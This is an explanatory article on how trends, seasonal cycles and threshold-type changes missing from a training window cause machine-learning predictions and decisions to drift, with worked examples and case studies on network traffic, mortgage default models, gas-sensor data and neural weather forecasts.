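# How trends and seasonal cycles missing from training data make machine-learning decisions go wrong over time

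## What a trained model assumes about time

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that a computer program has fitted to past examples. Each example pairs some inputs, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, with an outcome, such as whether the patient returned to hospital within a month. During training, the program adjusts numbers in the function, called parameters, until the outputs come close to the recorded outcomes. The parameters usually stay fixed after that, and people apply the function to new cases, for example to judge whether a payment looks fraudulent or predict how much electricity a city will need tomorrow.

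A model's training examples come from one period, the training window, and the new cases come from later. If the window ran from May to July, the parameters reflect nothing about winter and would barely reflect a ten-year rise in prices. A model with such a gap can work well at first and then gradually go wrong, or go wrong every winter and recover every spring, while the software runs normally throughout. Treating the data as something that changes with time helps explain these failures.

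### Accuracy belongs to a distribution

Write $x$ for the inputs, $y$ for the outcome, and $P_t(x, y)$ for the probability of meeting a given combination of the two at time $t$. Statisticians call this the joint distribution. The share of cases that a model $f$ gets wrong at time $t$ is then

$$R_t = \int L(y, f(x))\, P_t(x, y)\, dx\, dy,$$

where $L$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. This is the ordinary formula for classification error, which Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, also use, with a subscript for time. Both the model and the distribution enter into it, so $R_t$ can change although nobody has touched the model.

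Developers estimate a model's error by testing it on examples held back from training, which normally come from the same time window as the training data. A test accuracy of 92 percent therefore applies to cases like those in the window, and it reliably indicates next year's accuracy only if next year's distribution is the same. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) states that traditional batch learning assumes one unchanging process generates the data for training, testing and deployment. When this assumption fails, the model's output may look no different. Hernandez-Orallo, Martinez-Plumed and colleagues, in *Distributional shift*, mention spam filters that misjudge new forms of spam, often with high confidence.

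A model has to assume some stability, though. Widmer and Kubat, in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, cite an extreme case from learning theory: if the right answer flips at random between "always yes" and "always no" after every example, no learner can track it. Past data are useful to the extent that the future resembles them, and in practice it is hard to know in which respects it will and for how long.

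### Covariate, label and concept drift

Drift is any change in the joint distribution over time, so that $P_t(x, y) \neq P_u(x, y)$ for two times $t$ and $u$. The rules of probability allow two ways of splitting that distribution:

$$P_t(x, y) = P_t(y \mid x)\,P_t(x) = P_t(x \mid y)\,P_t(y).$$

Here $P_t(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the outcome given the inputs. Researchers classify drift by which factor changes. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) does this for software that estimates what students know.

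In covariate drift, the distribution of inputs $P_t(x)$ changes while their relation to the outcome stays the same. A phone app that names garden birds from photographs receives pictures full of green leaves in June and snow in January, but the season doesn't change which species a given photograph shows. In label drift, the distribution of outcomes $P_t(y)$ changes while each outcome still produces the same inputs. Influenza causes much the same fever and cough all year, but far more people have it in January than in July. In concept drift, the relation $P_t(y \mid x)$ itself changes, so the same barometer reading and wind can mean rain in one season and a dry day in another.

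Covariate drift, a change in how often different inputs occur, can be harmless. If a model has the relation right for every possible input, it does not matter which inputs become more common, as Amos Storkey explains in a chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues). Drift becomes a problem when the model is too simple for the relation. A straight line, for example, may fit the gentle beginning of a curve very well but miss badly once the inputs move further along it.

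Label drift causes errors by moving the best dividing line between outcomes. Moreno-Torres and colleagues give an example with a single input, which averages 1.5 in cases with the outcome and −1.5 in cases without it, with a variance of 0.5 in each group. When the two groups are equally common, the best dividing line is 0. If the outcome's share rises to 80 percent, the best line moves to about −0.23, because a borderline value now more probably belongs to the more common group. A model trained on the even split still divides at 0.

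The definitions overlap. In that example, label drift also changed $P_t(y \mid x)$, the probability of the outcome at a given input value, even though neither group itself changed. The names describe where a change began. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call a change in the relation the hardest of the standard cases, and they set aside changes in several factors at once as rarer and, at the time, impossible to solve. It seems doubtful that such combined changes are rarer in seasonal data, since winter alters both the background of the bird photographs and which birds come to the garden.

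### Where the terms came from

The phrase "concept drift" was in print by 1986, when Jeffrey Schlimmer and Richard Granger used it in the subtitle of a conference paper, *Beyond Incremental Processing*. *Incremental Learning from Noisy Data*, their journal article of the same year, illustrates drift with a fox that has to revise its idea of prey as rabbits' coats change between summer and winter, and with a volcanic eruption after which the old signs of rain may no longer work. They also recognized a lasting difficulty, which is that a learner can't tell from a single wrong prediction whether it is noise or the start of a change.

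In a 1994 technical report, Widmer and Kubat described a "hidden context", something that governs the relation between inputs and outcome but is not among the inputs. For example, weather-prediction rules may vary radically with the season. Another example is a program that spread work across a cluster of computers using only the lengths of their queues, although what counted as an overloaded machine depended on the kind of work in the queues. Widmer and Kubat noted that old contexts can reappear, and they designed programs that stored earlier rules in case they did. On this account, whether a seasonal change counts as concept drift depends partly on what the developers chose to record. The relation between barometer readings and rain shifts with the season, but it may be steady once the date is included as an input.

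The term "dataset shift" came later, and Moreno-Torres and colleagues trace it to a 2009 book edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues. There it covers every case in which the joint distribution differs between training and use. Moreno-Torres and colleagues list half a dozen other names for the same idea and complain that the confusion makes the literature hard to search. The confusion has persisted. *Understanding Concept Drift* (Webb, Lee and colleagues, 2017) applies "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution. It is clearer to call any such change "drift" and to use "concept drift" only for a change in the relation between inputs and outcome.

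*Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (Steimers and Schneider, 2022) presents a taxonomy of risks drawn up for a German institute for occupational safety. It defines "data drift" as a change in the inputs that alters the joint distribution, and often ties it to training data that don't cover the full range of inputs. Its first example is a failure to account for seasonal changes. It also lists seasonal change among the external causes that can affect a model already in service, sometimes where retraining is not feasible.

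### Trend, seasonal cycle and threshold-type drift

Changes can be classified by their pattern over time as well as by what changes. A trend continues in one direction for longer than the training window. A seasonal cycle repeats with a fixed period, such as a day, a week or a year. Threshold-type drift begins when some quantity or event crosses a limit, and then persists, with a clear before and after. The fox faces a seasonal cycle, and the volcano produces threshold-type drift.

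Suppose a model that forecasts a town's daily electricity use is trained on a single January, when the town used 100 units a day. Nobody updates the model, so it keeps forecasting 100. In one version of the town, daily use grows by one unit each month. In a second, it climbs to 140 every July and falls back to 100 every January. In a third, it stays at 100 until a factory opens in the ninth month and permanently adds 30 units. The table gives the size of the forecast error in each version, ignoring random daily variation.

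| Months after training | Trend | Seasonal cycle | Threshold-type drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 40 | 0 |
| 12 | 12 | 0 | 30 |
| 18 | 18 | 40 | 30 |
| 24 | 24 | 0 | 30 |

Under the trend, the error climbs from the level measured in testing, with no distinct starting date. Under the seasonal cycle, the error repeatedly rises and disappears, so an engineer who checked the forecasts only each January would find nothing wrong. Under threshold-type drift, the error stays flat, jumps, and then stays flat at a higher level.

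Researchers mostly use slightly different names. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) distinguishes sudden, gradual, incremental and recurrent drift. Threshold-type drift is close to sudden drift, and a seasonal cycle is recurrent drift that follows the calendar. Recurrent drift also includes patterns that return without a fixed date, such as changes in market mood. A trend is nearest to incremental drift, which *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) describes as a small change to the data-generating process at every step. In gradual drift, an old and a new process instead operate side by side during the transition. According to *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025), fraud can show all of these patterns, with new tactics appearing overnight after a policy change, slow adaptation over months, and a spike every year around Black Friday.

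Real records are messier than the table. Webb and colleagues examined electricity data from south-eastern Australia for May 1996 to December 1998. On 2 May 1997 a trial market opened between the states, and the drift in the inputs increased sharply. Three of the five inputs had been constant until then, so a model trained on the earlier months could have learned nothing from those three. Afterwards they kept varying instead of settling at a new level. The other two inputs, the New South Wales price and demand, had varied all along.

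The same researchers found a weekly cycle in airline data. In the first two weeks, the mix of flights changed a lot from Friday to Saturday and from Saturday to Sunday, but very little from one weekday to the next. There was almost no change between the two weeks as a whole. The cycle broke down over the next two weeks, and the researchers could not determine why because the records were undated. Punctuality, the outcome to predict, did not follow the inputs' weekly cycle at all, so a cycle in the inputs is weak evidence of a cycle in the errors.

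### From a prediction to a decision

Many models output a probability, and the system or its user acts when that probability is above a decision threshold, for example by operating on a patient or blocking a payment. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases another. *Two-hour dynamic reassessment of noninvasive ventilation failure risk* reports that, for patients on breathing support, lower thresholds caught more of those whose treatment would fail but also labelled more of those whose treatment would succeed as high risk.

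*Development and validation of prediction model to estimate 10-year risk* points out that a threshold of 50 percent treats a false alarm and a missed case as equally bad, which is often incorrect. Let $p$ be the probability of a case, $m$ the harm from a missed case and $a$ the harm from a false alarm. Acting is better than not acting when $p \times m$ exceeds $(1-p) \times a$, that is, when $p$ is above $a/(a+m)$. If a missed case is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold should be 10 percent.

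Suppose patients receive a treatment when their predicted risk is at least 10 percent, and drift leaves every prediction two percentage points too low. A patient whose true risk is 40 percent gets a prediction of 38 percent and is still treated, but one whose true risk is 11 percent gets a prediction of 9 percent and is sent home. The error changes the decision only for patients with a true risk between 10 and 12 percent, so the harm from a small error depends on how many cases lie close to the threshold.

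Steimers and Schneider treat a case's distance from the decision boundary as a sign of reliability only in regions where training data are plentiful. Where data are sparse, the position of the boundary is partly guesswork, and drift can move cases into those regions.

### Discrimination and calibration

Discrimination is how well a model ranks cases from low to high risk. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who has the outcome got a higher prediction than a randomly chosen person who does not, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means perfect discrimination (*Prognostic Research in Traumatic Brain Injury*). Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about ten of 100 patients with a predicted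 risk of 10 percent should have the outcome.

A model can rank cases well by risk (discrimination) but estimate the risks themselves badly (calibration). The 2019 article *Calibration* notes that estimated risks may be too high for every patient even when the ranking is good, and that researchers check calibration far less often than discrimination.

Suppose a clinic's model sorts 300 patients into three groups of 100, with predicted risks of 5, 10 and 20 percent. In the first year, 5, 10 and 20 of them fall ill, so the model is perfectly calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.66. A few years later, the illness has become twice as common in every group. The model predicts the same risks for 300 similar patients, but 10, 20 and 40 fall ill. Every predicted risk is now half the true one, yet the ranking is unchanged and the AUROC has risen slightly, to 0.69. If the clinic treats only patients with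 a predicted risk above 15 percent, the 100 patients in the middle group go untreated even though their true risk is 20 percent.

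## What a short training window cannot show

The electricity model described above was trained on a single January, so it had no information about growth or about summer. Most training windows are longer and show some change. But if demand rose from March to June, it may be growing from year to year, or it may rise every spring, and records from those months alone usually aren't enough to tell which.

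### Why part of a cycle looks like a trend

Analysts often treat a series of monthly measurements as a sum of four parts:

$$y_t = \ell + b\,t + s_t + e_t.$$

Here $\ell$ is the level, $b$ is the trend (the change per month), $s_t$ is a seasonal term that repeats every twelve months, and $e_t$ is noise. A smooth season can take the form

$$s_t = \alpha \sin(2\pi t/12) + \beta \cos(2\pi t/12),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ together set the size of the swing and the date of its peak.

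To fit this model, a program searches for the values of $\ell$, $b$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that best reproduce the record. Each value multiplies a column of numbers. The column for the trend contains the month numbers, and the column for $\alpha$ contains the sine of each month. The program can separate the effects of two columns only if they have different shapes over the training window. If they rise together, it can give more weight to one and less to the other with almost no effect on the fit. Statisticians call such columns collinear.

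Over months 0 to 3, the trend column is 0, 1, 2, 3 and the sine column is 0, 0.5, 0.87, 1. Their correlation is 0.97, where 1 would mean the columns differ only in scale and starting value.

Suppose demand follows this rule exactly, with no noise at all:

$$y_t = 100 + 0.5\,t + 20 \sin(2\pi t/12).$$

Demand grows by half a unit a month and swings 20 units above and below that path each year. The first four values are 100, 110.5, 118.32 and 121.5. A developer who has only these four months fits a straight line by least squares. The average month is 1.5 and the average demand is 112.58, so the slope is

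$$\hat b = \frac{\sum (t - 1.5)\,y_t}{\sum (t-1.5)^2} = \frac{-150 - 55.25 + 59.16 + 182.25}{5} = \frac{36.16}{5} \approx 7.23.$$

The fitted slope of 7.23 is more than fourteen times the true trend of 0.5. The line starts at $112.58 - 1.5 \times 7.23 \approx 101.73$, and for month 9 it predicts $101.73 + 9 \times 7.23 \approx 166.8$. This is almost twice the true value of $100 + 4.5 - 20 = 84.5$.

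The developer would see nothing wrong within the four months, because the line is never off by much more than 2 units and accounts for 95 percent of the variance in demand. If the developer had started collecting data six months later, the slope would have been −6.2, and the model would have predicted a steep decline in a growing market.

A model with a seasonal term does better in principle, because four months of noise-free data are just enough to determine its four unknowns exactly. But even a little noise makes estimates from so few months unreliable. The table shows the typical error (the standard error) in the estimated trend when the program fits all four unknowns together and each month's demand has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 unit, or about 1 percent.

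| Months of data | Typical error in the estimated monthly trend |
|---|---|
| 4 | 15.4 |
| 6 | 2.4 |
| 9 | 0.45 |
| 12 | 0.14 |
| 24 | 0.03 |

The true trend is 0.5 per month. With four months of data, the typical error is about thirty times as large. With nine months, the error is about the same size as the trend, and the trend stands out clearly only after a full year.

The table understates the problem, because it assumes that the seasonal pattern is a perfect wave with a known period. Real seasonal patterns are irregular, with a dip at Christmas or a jump when schools open. If the developer allows for this by fitting a separate value for each calendar month, twelve months of data can't reveal the trend, however little noise there is, because the monthly values can adjust to cancel any slope the program tries. The thirteenth month is the first that can be compared with the same month of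 another year.

A longer record also helps little if the model has no seasonal term. A straight line fitted to the first twelve months of the example has a slope of −2.6, because the high half of the year came first. With two years of data the slope is −0.3, and with three it is 0.15, which has the right sign. Even a line with the correct slope would miss by about 20 units at every peak and trough.

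### Nearly three years of Czech network traffic

Koumar, Hynek and colleagues (2026) tested these points on real records in *CESNET-TimeSeries 26*. They recorded 995 days of traffic, from 9 October 2023 to 30 June 2026, on CESNET3, the network that connects Czech universities, research institutes and other public institutions to the internet. About half a million people use it daily. Their earlier dataset from the same network covered only 40 weeks, less than a full year. Forecasts of such traffic matter because many security programs raise an alert when traffic differs too much from the forecast.

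The researchers first compared the strength of the weekly and annual cycles. They split each institution's daily traffic into a trend, a weekly component, an annual component and a remainder. After removing the trend, they scored each cycle from 0 to 1 by how much of the remaining variation it explained. The annual cycle was stronger for 96.8 percent of the 280 institutions with enough data. The median score was 0.83 for the annual cycle and 0.49 for the weekly one.

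These figures probably overstate the annual cycle. In less than three years of data, each date occurs only two or three times, so an annual component can fit a good deal of chance variation. The weekly component is less prone to this because it has to fit about 140 weeks at once. Other results from the study also suggest a less consistent annual pattern. About half of the institutions carried significantly less traffic during the summer recess than in term, but 17 percent carried significantly more, and the rest showed no significant difference.

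In a more direct test, Koumar and colleagues made forecasts for one institution, a university-like network numbered 74. They trained models on windows of different lengths, with and without an annual term, and used each model to forecast the next 28 days. They repeated this from many starting dates. The annual term began to help once the window covered one complete cycle. Shorter windows contained only part of the annual curve, which the model could not separate from the trend, so the annual term made the forecasts worse.

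The accuracy measure was the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides a forecast's average error by the average error of a naive method, such as repeating an earlier value. A score below 1 means the model's average error was smaller than the naive method's. A model trained on 40 weeks had a median MASE of 1.37. When trained on two full annual cycles, the same kind of model scored 0.87 with an annual term and 1.39 without one. More than doubling the history helped only when the model had a term that could represent a yearly cycle.

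The break-even point and the three MASE scores all come from one test on institution 74. The arithmetic in the table above gives no reason to expect a limit of exactly one cycle everywhere, since the limit depends on how noisy the series is and how regular its season is. The study also has broader evidence for the general point. Across 255 institutions, those whose traffic dropped further in summer tended to gain more from the annual term (an absolute rank correlation of 0.57).

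Some series gained nothing from adding other terms to a weekly one. For institution 101, an office-like network, every model with a weekly term did equally well. The researchers also had about four and a half years of records for one small part of the network, enough to train a model on three full yearly cycles and forecast a whole fourth year. For the number of connections, adding an annual term to a weekly one cut the average percentage error from 60.7 to 53.2. For the volume of data sent, the error was 81.5 without the annual term and 81.6 with it. A few large transfers could dominate any week's volume, and these didn't recur at the same time each year.

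A model needs a full year of data to learn an irregular annual pattern, but the full year only helps if such a pattern exists and the model can represent it. Adding the date to the model's inputs is one way to let it do so.

### How many cycles each task needs

One cycle of data is enough to fit a seasonal pattern but not to show that the pattern repeats. In the small part of the CESNET3 network with the longest records, the number of connections rose about tenfold between April and July 2023 and then fell back. A single address caused 99.5 percent of the excess. It appeared in April, vanished in July and never returned, but someone with data from 2023 alone might have concluded that the network is busy every spring.

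Checking for repetition takes at least two cycles. Koumar and colleagues compared institution 74's daily profile in its first year with that in its second and found a correlation of 0.825 after shifting one by two days. The office-like network showed no such match. The university's vacations also cut traffic by similar amounts in successive cycles, to roughly 10, 13 and 16 percent of its usual level. A monitoring program likewise needs data from at least two cycles to treat the Christmas lull as normal instead of raising an alarm.

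Developers need a third yearly cycle of data to test a forecast for a whole year ahead, because they have to keep one complete cycle out of training and still have enough left to learn from.

A longer record can also show whether a sudden change is permanent. In November 2023, a change to the universities' shared Wi-Fi service, Eduroam, raised the number of active addresses on the network. With 40 weeks of data, the researchers could only describe this as a shift of unknown duration. After two and a half more years, the number had still not returned to its earlier level, so they could classify the shift as a lasting change, or threshold-type drift.

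Slow growth can take longer still to measure. Total daily traffic on CESNET3 grew by about 0.85 terabytes, or 5 percent, each year, while the summer recess cut it by 5.38 terabytes. Over 40 weeks, the growth adds up to about 0.65 terabytes, less than the uncertainty in the seasonal estimates. Over 2.7 years, it adds up to about 2.3 terabytes, which is enough to detect. Someone planning the network's capacity from only 40 weeks of data could easily have mistaken the autumn rise for long-term growth, or missed the growth.

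Even a well-measured trend in a total may come mostly from a few of its parts. In the small part of the network with the longest records, the volume of data grew by 277 percent in about four and a half years. Excluding one of its 135 addresses reduces that growth to 88 percent, and excluding a second as well reduces it to 26 percent. A model that extended the total would mostly be forecasting the traffic of those two addresses.

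Geologists face the same problem when they use satellite positioning to measure how fast the ground is moving. The motion they want to measure is often a few millimetres a year or less, and the ground also rises and sinks as water and air shift above it. UNAVCO's analysts left out stations with less than three years of data when they combined results into a reference frame for North America, according to the *GAGE Velocity Field Release Notes 20241228* (2024). Three years may still be too few. *Geodetic secular velocity errors due to interannual surface loading deformation* examined two decades of predicted ground movement and found that shifts in water and air lasting several years distort the long-run rate. With five years of data, the median error in vertical velocity over the continents was 0.5 millimetres a year.

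The number of years of data a model needs depends on the slowest change that matters. Five years contain five complete annual cycles, which may be ample for learning seasonal patterns but too short to show slower changes.

### Credit cycles and American mortgages

Some slow changes in the economy are cyclical. Lending, house prices and employment tend to rise for some years and then fall. If such a cycle lasted ten years, the four-month window in the worked example would correspond to a little over three years of data. A lender with three years of data showing rising house prices would be in the same position as the developer who saw demand climb from month 0 to month 3. The rise would be a trend for the lender's model because it lasts longer than the training window.

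Credit and business cycles are also harder to model than the seasons because they have no fixed length, so a developer can't add a wave with a known period to the model. Recording several full cycles could take decades, and lending rules will probably change in that time.

Before the American mortgage crisis that began in 2007, banks had bundled home loans into securities, and rating agencies used statistical models to estimate how many borrowers would default. According to *Financial Bubbles, Real Estate bubbles, Derivative Bubbles* (2009), the default rates in those models were based partly on the years 1990 to 2000, when house prices were rising and few borrowers defaulted. The models therefore couldn't properly allow for a general fall in house prices, in which many borrowers would default together.

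Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, reconstructed this kind of failure with data on subprime mortgages, home loans to borrowers with weak credit. They fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, to loans issued from 1997 to 2000. Its inputs included the borrower's credit score, the loan's size relative to the house's value, the interest rate and how fully the borrower had documented income and assets. They then used the model to predict which loans issued from 2001 to 2006 would default within two years.

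The model predicted too few defaults in each of those years, and the shortfall tended to grow. Among loans issued in 2004, 13.9 percent defaulted, and the model's average prediction was 7.8 percentage points too low. For loans issued in 2006, it was 25.5 points too low.

A test within the early period would have given little warning. When Rajan and colleagues trained a model on poorly documented loans from 1997 and 1998 and applied it to similar loans from 1999, the average error was close to zero. It was also close to zero when they added the 1999 loans to the training data and applied the model to loans from 2000.

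They also checked how much the model would have improved with newer data and with future house prices as an input. The table shows how far the average prediction fell short, in percentage points.

| Loans issued in | Trained on 1997–2000 | Trained on all years from 1997 to the year before | The same, with future house prices known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

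Extending the training window cut the error by about two fifths. Adding future house prices, which no real lender could have known, cut it further, but the model's predictions were still too optimistic.

Falling house prices can't be the whole explanation, because the model also predicted too few defaults among loans issued from 2001 to 2004, whose outcomes were mostly measured while prices were still rising. Rajan and colleagues point instead to a change in how lenders behaved. Lenders sold about 30 percent of new subprime loans to investors in 1997 and almost 85 percent in 2006. A lender who plans to sell a loan has less reason than one who keeps it to find out whether the borrower's job is secure, because investors see only the recorded facts, such as the credit score. So over the years, loans went to riskier borrowers at a given credit score. This was concept drift that followed a trend,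 and a training window from 1997 to 2000 covered only its beginning.

Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, doubt that loan sales are the full explanation. They used a much broader set of mortgages, issued from 2004 to 2016, trained a separate model on each year's loans, and applied every model to every year. Many models also failed on loans issued after 2008, when the market for these privately issued securities had almost disappeared.

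The errors went in both directions. A model trained on home-purchase loans from 2007, the worst year, predicted too many defaults for every other year, from 12 percent too many for 2008 loans to 363 percent too many for 2015 loans. A model trained on loans from 2015, a good year, missed more than 84 percent of the defaults among the 2007 loans. The models did much better when conditions changed little. For loans from 2013 to 2016, the predictions of a model trained on 2012 loans ranged from 20 percent too low to 5 percent too high.

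Kiefer and Mayock argue that the same input can signal different levels of risk as the economy changes. A borrower who makes no down payment is in little danger while house prices are rising, because the house soon becomes worth more than the loan. When prices fall, the same borrower quickly owes more than the house is worth. In their model for 2007 loans, borrowing nearly the full price or more raised the chance of default by roughly 18 percentage points, compared with borrowing less than 60 percent of it. For purchase loans from 2016, the difference was 0.9 points.

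A more flexible model did not solve the problem. The researchers also tried random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees and can represent complicated relations between inputs. These were typically less accurate than logistic regression on years outside the training window, even when both models received the actual later path of house prices, interest rates and unemployment. This is to be expected if the short training window is the problem, since a flexible model can only learn relations that its training data contain.

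Training on a single year is extreme, so the largest errors overstate what a careful lender should expect. Kiefer and Mayock therefore also trained models on all the years except the one they wanted to predict. This generally made the logistic regressions more stable but did little for the random forests. The test also favoured the models, because the training data included later years that a real lender would not yet have seen. Data from a whole credit cycle seem to help some models, but a lender can't tell from them which part of the cycle comes next.

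The two studies disagree about why the relation between inputs and defaults changed. Under either explanation, a lender in 2000 whose training data began in 1997 would have found little sign of the change in that data.

### When each outcome comes from different dates

A dataset can cover a long period and still have this fault if each outcome was recorded in a different part of that period. Suppose a hospital collects chest X-rays of pneumonia patients in winter and of healthy people in summer, and replaces its scanner in between. Every image from the old scanner then shows pneumonia, and every image from the new one shows healthy lungs. A model can separate the two groups perfectly by recognizing the scanner, without learning anything about lungs.

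This is collinearity again, now between the outcome and the date. Suppose a sensor gives an average reading of $g_A$ for gas A and $g_B$ for gas B, and its readings also drift by an amount $d$ that changes over time. If researchers record all of gas A in one month and all of gas B in another, the difference between the two averages is

$$(g_B - g_A) + (d_2 - d_1).$$

The data contain only the sum of the effects of the gases and the drift, so recording more data within the same two months cannot show how much each contributes.

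This happened in a dataset that researchers widely used to develop electronic noses, which identify gases from the readings of several sensors. A team led by Alexander Vergara published it in 2013. It holds 18,000 recordings of ten gases, made in a wind tunnel over 16 months with 72 sensors. The sensors' readings in clean air change as the sensors age and traces of earlier gases build up on them.

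In *Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations*, Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues (2021) read the recording times from the data files' names and found that the original team had recorded the gases in separate batches, often weeks apart, and had never switched gases from one trial to the next. The gas entered the tunnel 20 seconds into each trial. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the first tenth of a second, when the tunnel held only clean air. It identified the gas that was about to arrive with 94.3 percent accuracy because it had in effect learned to infer the date from the state of the sensors.

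The usual correction is to subtract each sensor's starting value, leaving only the changes during the trial. Accuracy in the first moment then fell to chance, as expected, but within five seconds it was clearly above chance again, well before the gas arrived. The way the readings moved during a trial had also changed over the months, so it too revealed the date.

To test how well the sensors could distinguish gases, Dennler and colleagues used the data that drift affected least. They kept three gases that the original team had recorded close together in time, dropped the sensor that drifted most, and used a group of sensors in a calmer position. After they subtracted the starting values, accuracy stayed close to the 33 percent expected from guessing until the gas arrived, then rose to slightly above 60 percent. On the full data, the same method had reached nearly 100 percent with ten gases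 to choose from.

Part of that gap may exist because the calmer position was also off to the side of the gas stream, where the sensors probably received less gas. That can't explain the result from the first tenth of a second, when there was no gas to detect. The researchers identified at least 17 publications whose results the problem may have affected. They also worry that others may have abandoned good methods because they couldn't match scores inflated by the problem.

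They recommend presenting the gases in random order and measuring a reference gas at short intervals to reveal the drift. If random order is impractical, they suggest recording several batches of each gas at different times, then training on some batches and testing on others. The original dataset covered 16 months, but each gas was recorded only during its own few stretches of that time. For a model that must recognize an outcome, the useful length of the training window is the time over which examples of that outcome were collected alongside examples of the others.

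## How long-run trends push decisions off target

When a training window closes, the model's parameters stop changing, but a trend carries on. Suppose the outcome for a case with inputs $x$, $t$ years after training, is

$$y_t = h(x) + g\,t + e_t.$$

Here $h(x)$ is the relation that the model learned, $g$ is a yearly change that the inputs do not capture, and $e_t$ is noise with an average of zero. The model keeps predicting $h(x)$, so its average error (prediction minus outcome) is $-g\,t$. If $g$ is positive, the predictions are too low on average, and the shortfall grows by $g$ each year.

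Errors in the same direction can do more damage than their size suggests, because they don't cancel. Suppose a bakery chain uses a model to forecast how many loaves to send to each of its 1,000 shops, and each forecast has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 10 loaves. Most of these errors cancel, so the typical error in the chain's total is only about $10\sqrt{1000} \approx 316$ loaves. But if demand has also risen by 2 loaves per shop since training, the chain sends about 2,000 loaves too few every day. A shop manager would have trouble noticing a shift of 2 loaves among random errors of 10.

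### Level drift and structural drift

Logistic regressions, like the models of mortgage default described above, add up a contribution from each input:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2 + \dots$$

Here $p$ is the predicted risk and $p/(1-p)$ is the odds. The intercept $a$ sets the general level of risk, and each coefficient $b$ sets how much an input raises or lowers it. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* (Liberski, Żerdziński and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways such a model can go out of date. In level drift, the average risk changes but the coefficients stay correct, so developers only need to re-estimate the intercept. In structural drift, the correct coefficients change too, so developers have to refit the model.

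Suppose a clinic treats everyone with a predicted risk of at least 10 percent. Better general health lowers every patient's odds of illness by 5 percent a year, and nobody updates the model.

| Years since training | True risk of a patient with a prediction of 10% | Predictions that lead to treatment although the true risk is below 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | none |
| 1 | 9.5% | 10.0% to 10.5% |
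| 5 | 7.9% | 10.0% to 12.6% |
| 10 | 6.2% | 10.0% to 15.7% |

The new mistakes are all unnecessary treatments, given to a wider range of patients each year. Because this is pure level drift, lowering the intercept by 0.51 (that is, $-10 \ln 0.95$) after ten years corrects every prediction.

The same repair can do harm under structural drift. Suppose half the clinic's patients have diabetes, and the model correctly predicts a risk of 20 percent for them and 10 percent for the others. Better diabetes care then cuts the risk for patients with diabetes to 12 percent, while the risk for the others stays at 10 percent. The average risk is now 11 percent, but the average prediction is still 15 percent. If the developers adjust only the intercept until the averages match, the predictions fall to 14.8 percent for patients with diabetes and 7.2 percent for the others. The clinic then stops treating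 the patients without diabetes, even though their predictions were correct before the repair.

Researchers can tell the two kinds of drift apart by fitting a new logistic regression to recent cases, with the old model's score as its only input. A slope near 1 and an intercept away from 0 suggest level drift, while a slope far from 1 suggests that the old coefficients no longer apply. But because the slope is a single number and a model may have dozens of coefficients, some of them can change a lot without affecting it.

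Even recalibration, the simpler repair, needs recent outcomes. In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026), recalibrating credit-risk models for a later period removed roughly 64 to 93 percent of the calibration error. But the recalibration used outcomes from that same period, which a lender wouldn't have when making the decisions.

### Why tree-based models level off

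Some models can't extend a trend beyond their training data, even when the date is among their inputs. A regression tree sorts the training examples into groups using a series of tests, such as whether the month number is above 30. Its prediction for a new case is the average outcome of the training examples in the same group. That average can't fall outside the range of outcomes in the group, so the tree never predicts a value outside the range in its training data. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, so it has the same limit.

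Suppose a developer trains a tree on months 0 to 35 from the earlier example of a town whose daily electricity use starts at 100 units and grows by one unit a month. The last group might contain months 33 to 35, with an average of 134. Every later month falls into this group, so the tree predicts 134 for month 60, when the town uses 160. Boosted trees, such as XGBoost, add up the outputs of many small trees. The sum can fall slightly outside the training range, but it also stays constant once the month number is above every cutoff in the trees.

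A straight line would predict month 60 exactly if growth continued. If growth had stopped after month 35, the line would be 25 units too high, while the tree would be off by only one. Anyone extending a line may also mistake part of a seasonal cycle for a trend. The tree's flat prediction is therefore sometimes safer, but its error grows without limit as long as a real trend continues.

The limit matters most when a model predicts a quantity, such as demand, a price or a temperature. For a yes-or-no outcome, a tree predicts the share of positive cases in each group, and that share goes out of date much as a logistic regression's intercept does.

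### Weather models in a warming climate

Neural networks, which pass their inputs through many layers of simple calculations, have no such fixed ceiling. But they are still fitted to past conditions and are not guaranteed to work correctly outside them. Weather forecasting is a good test because the climate is warming and researchers can measure the errors precisely.

In *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate* (2025), Landsberg and Barnes examined two neural-network weather models trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. NVIDIA's FourCastNet was trained on data from 1979 to 2015, and Huawei's Pangu-Weather on data from 1979 to 2017. Landsberg and Barnes compared the models' temperature forecasts for the five winters (December to February) from December 2020 to February 2025 with ERA5's temperatures over land, excluding Antarctica and Greenland.

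FourCastNet's forecasts were on average 0.35 °C too cold two days ahead and 0.45 °C too cold nine days ahead. Pangu's were on average 0.26 °C too cold at two days and 0.07 °C at nine. The forecast temperatures most closely resembled those of 15 to 20 years earlier, and 20 to 25 years earlier in the eastern United States.

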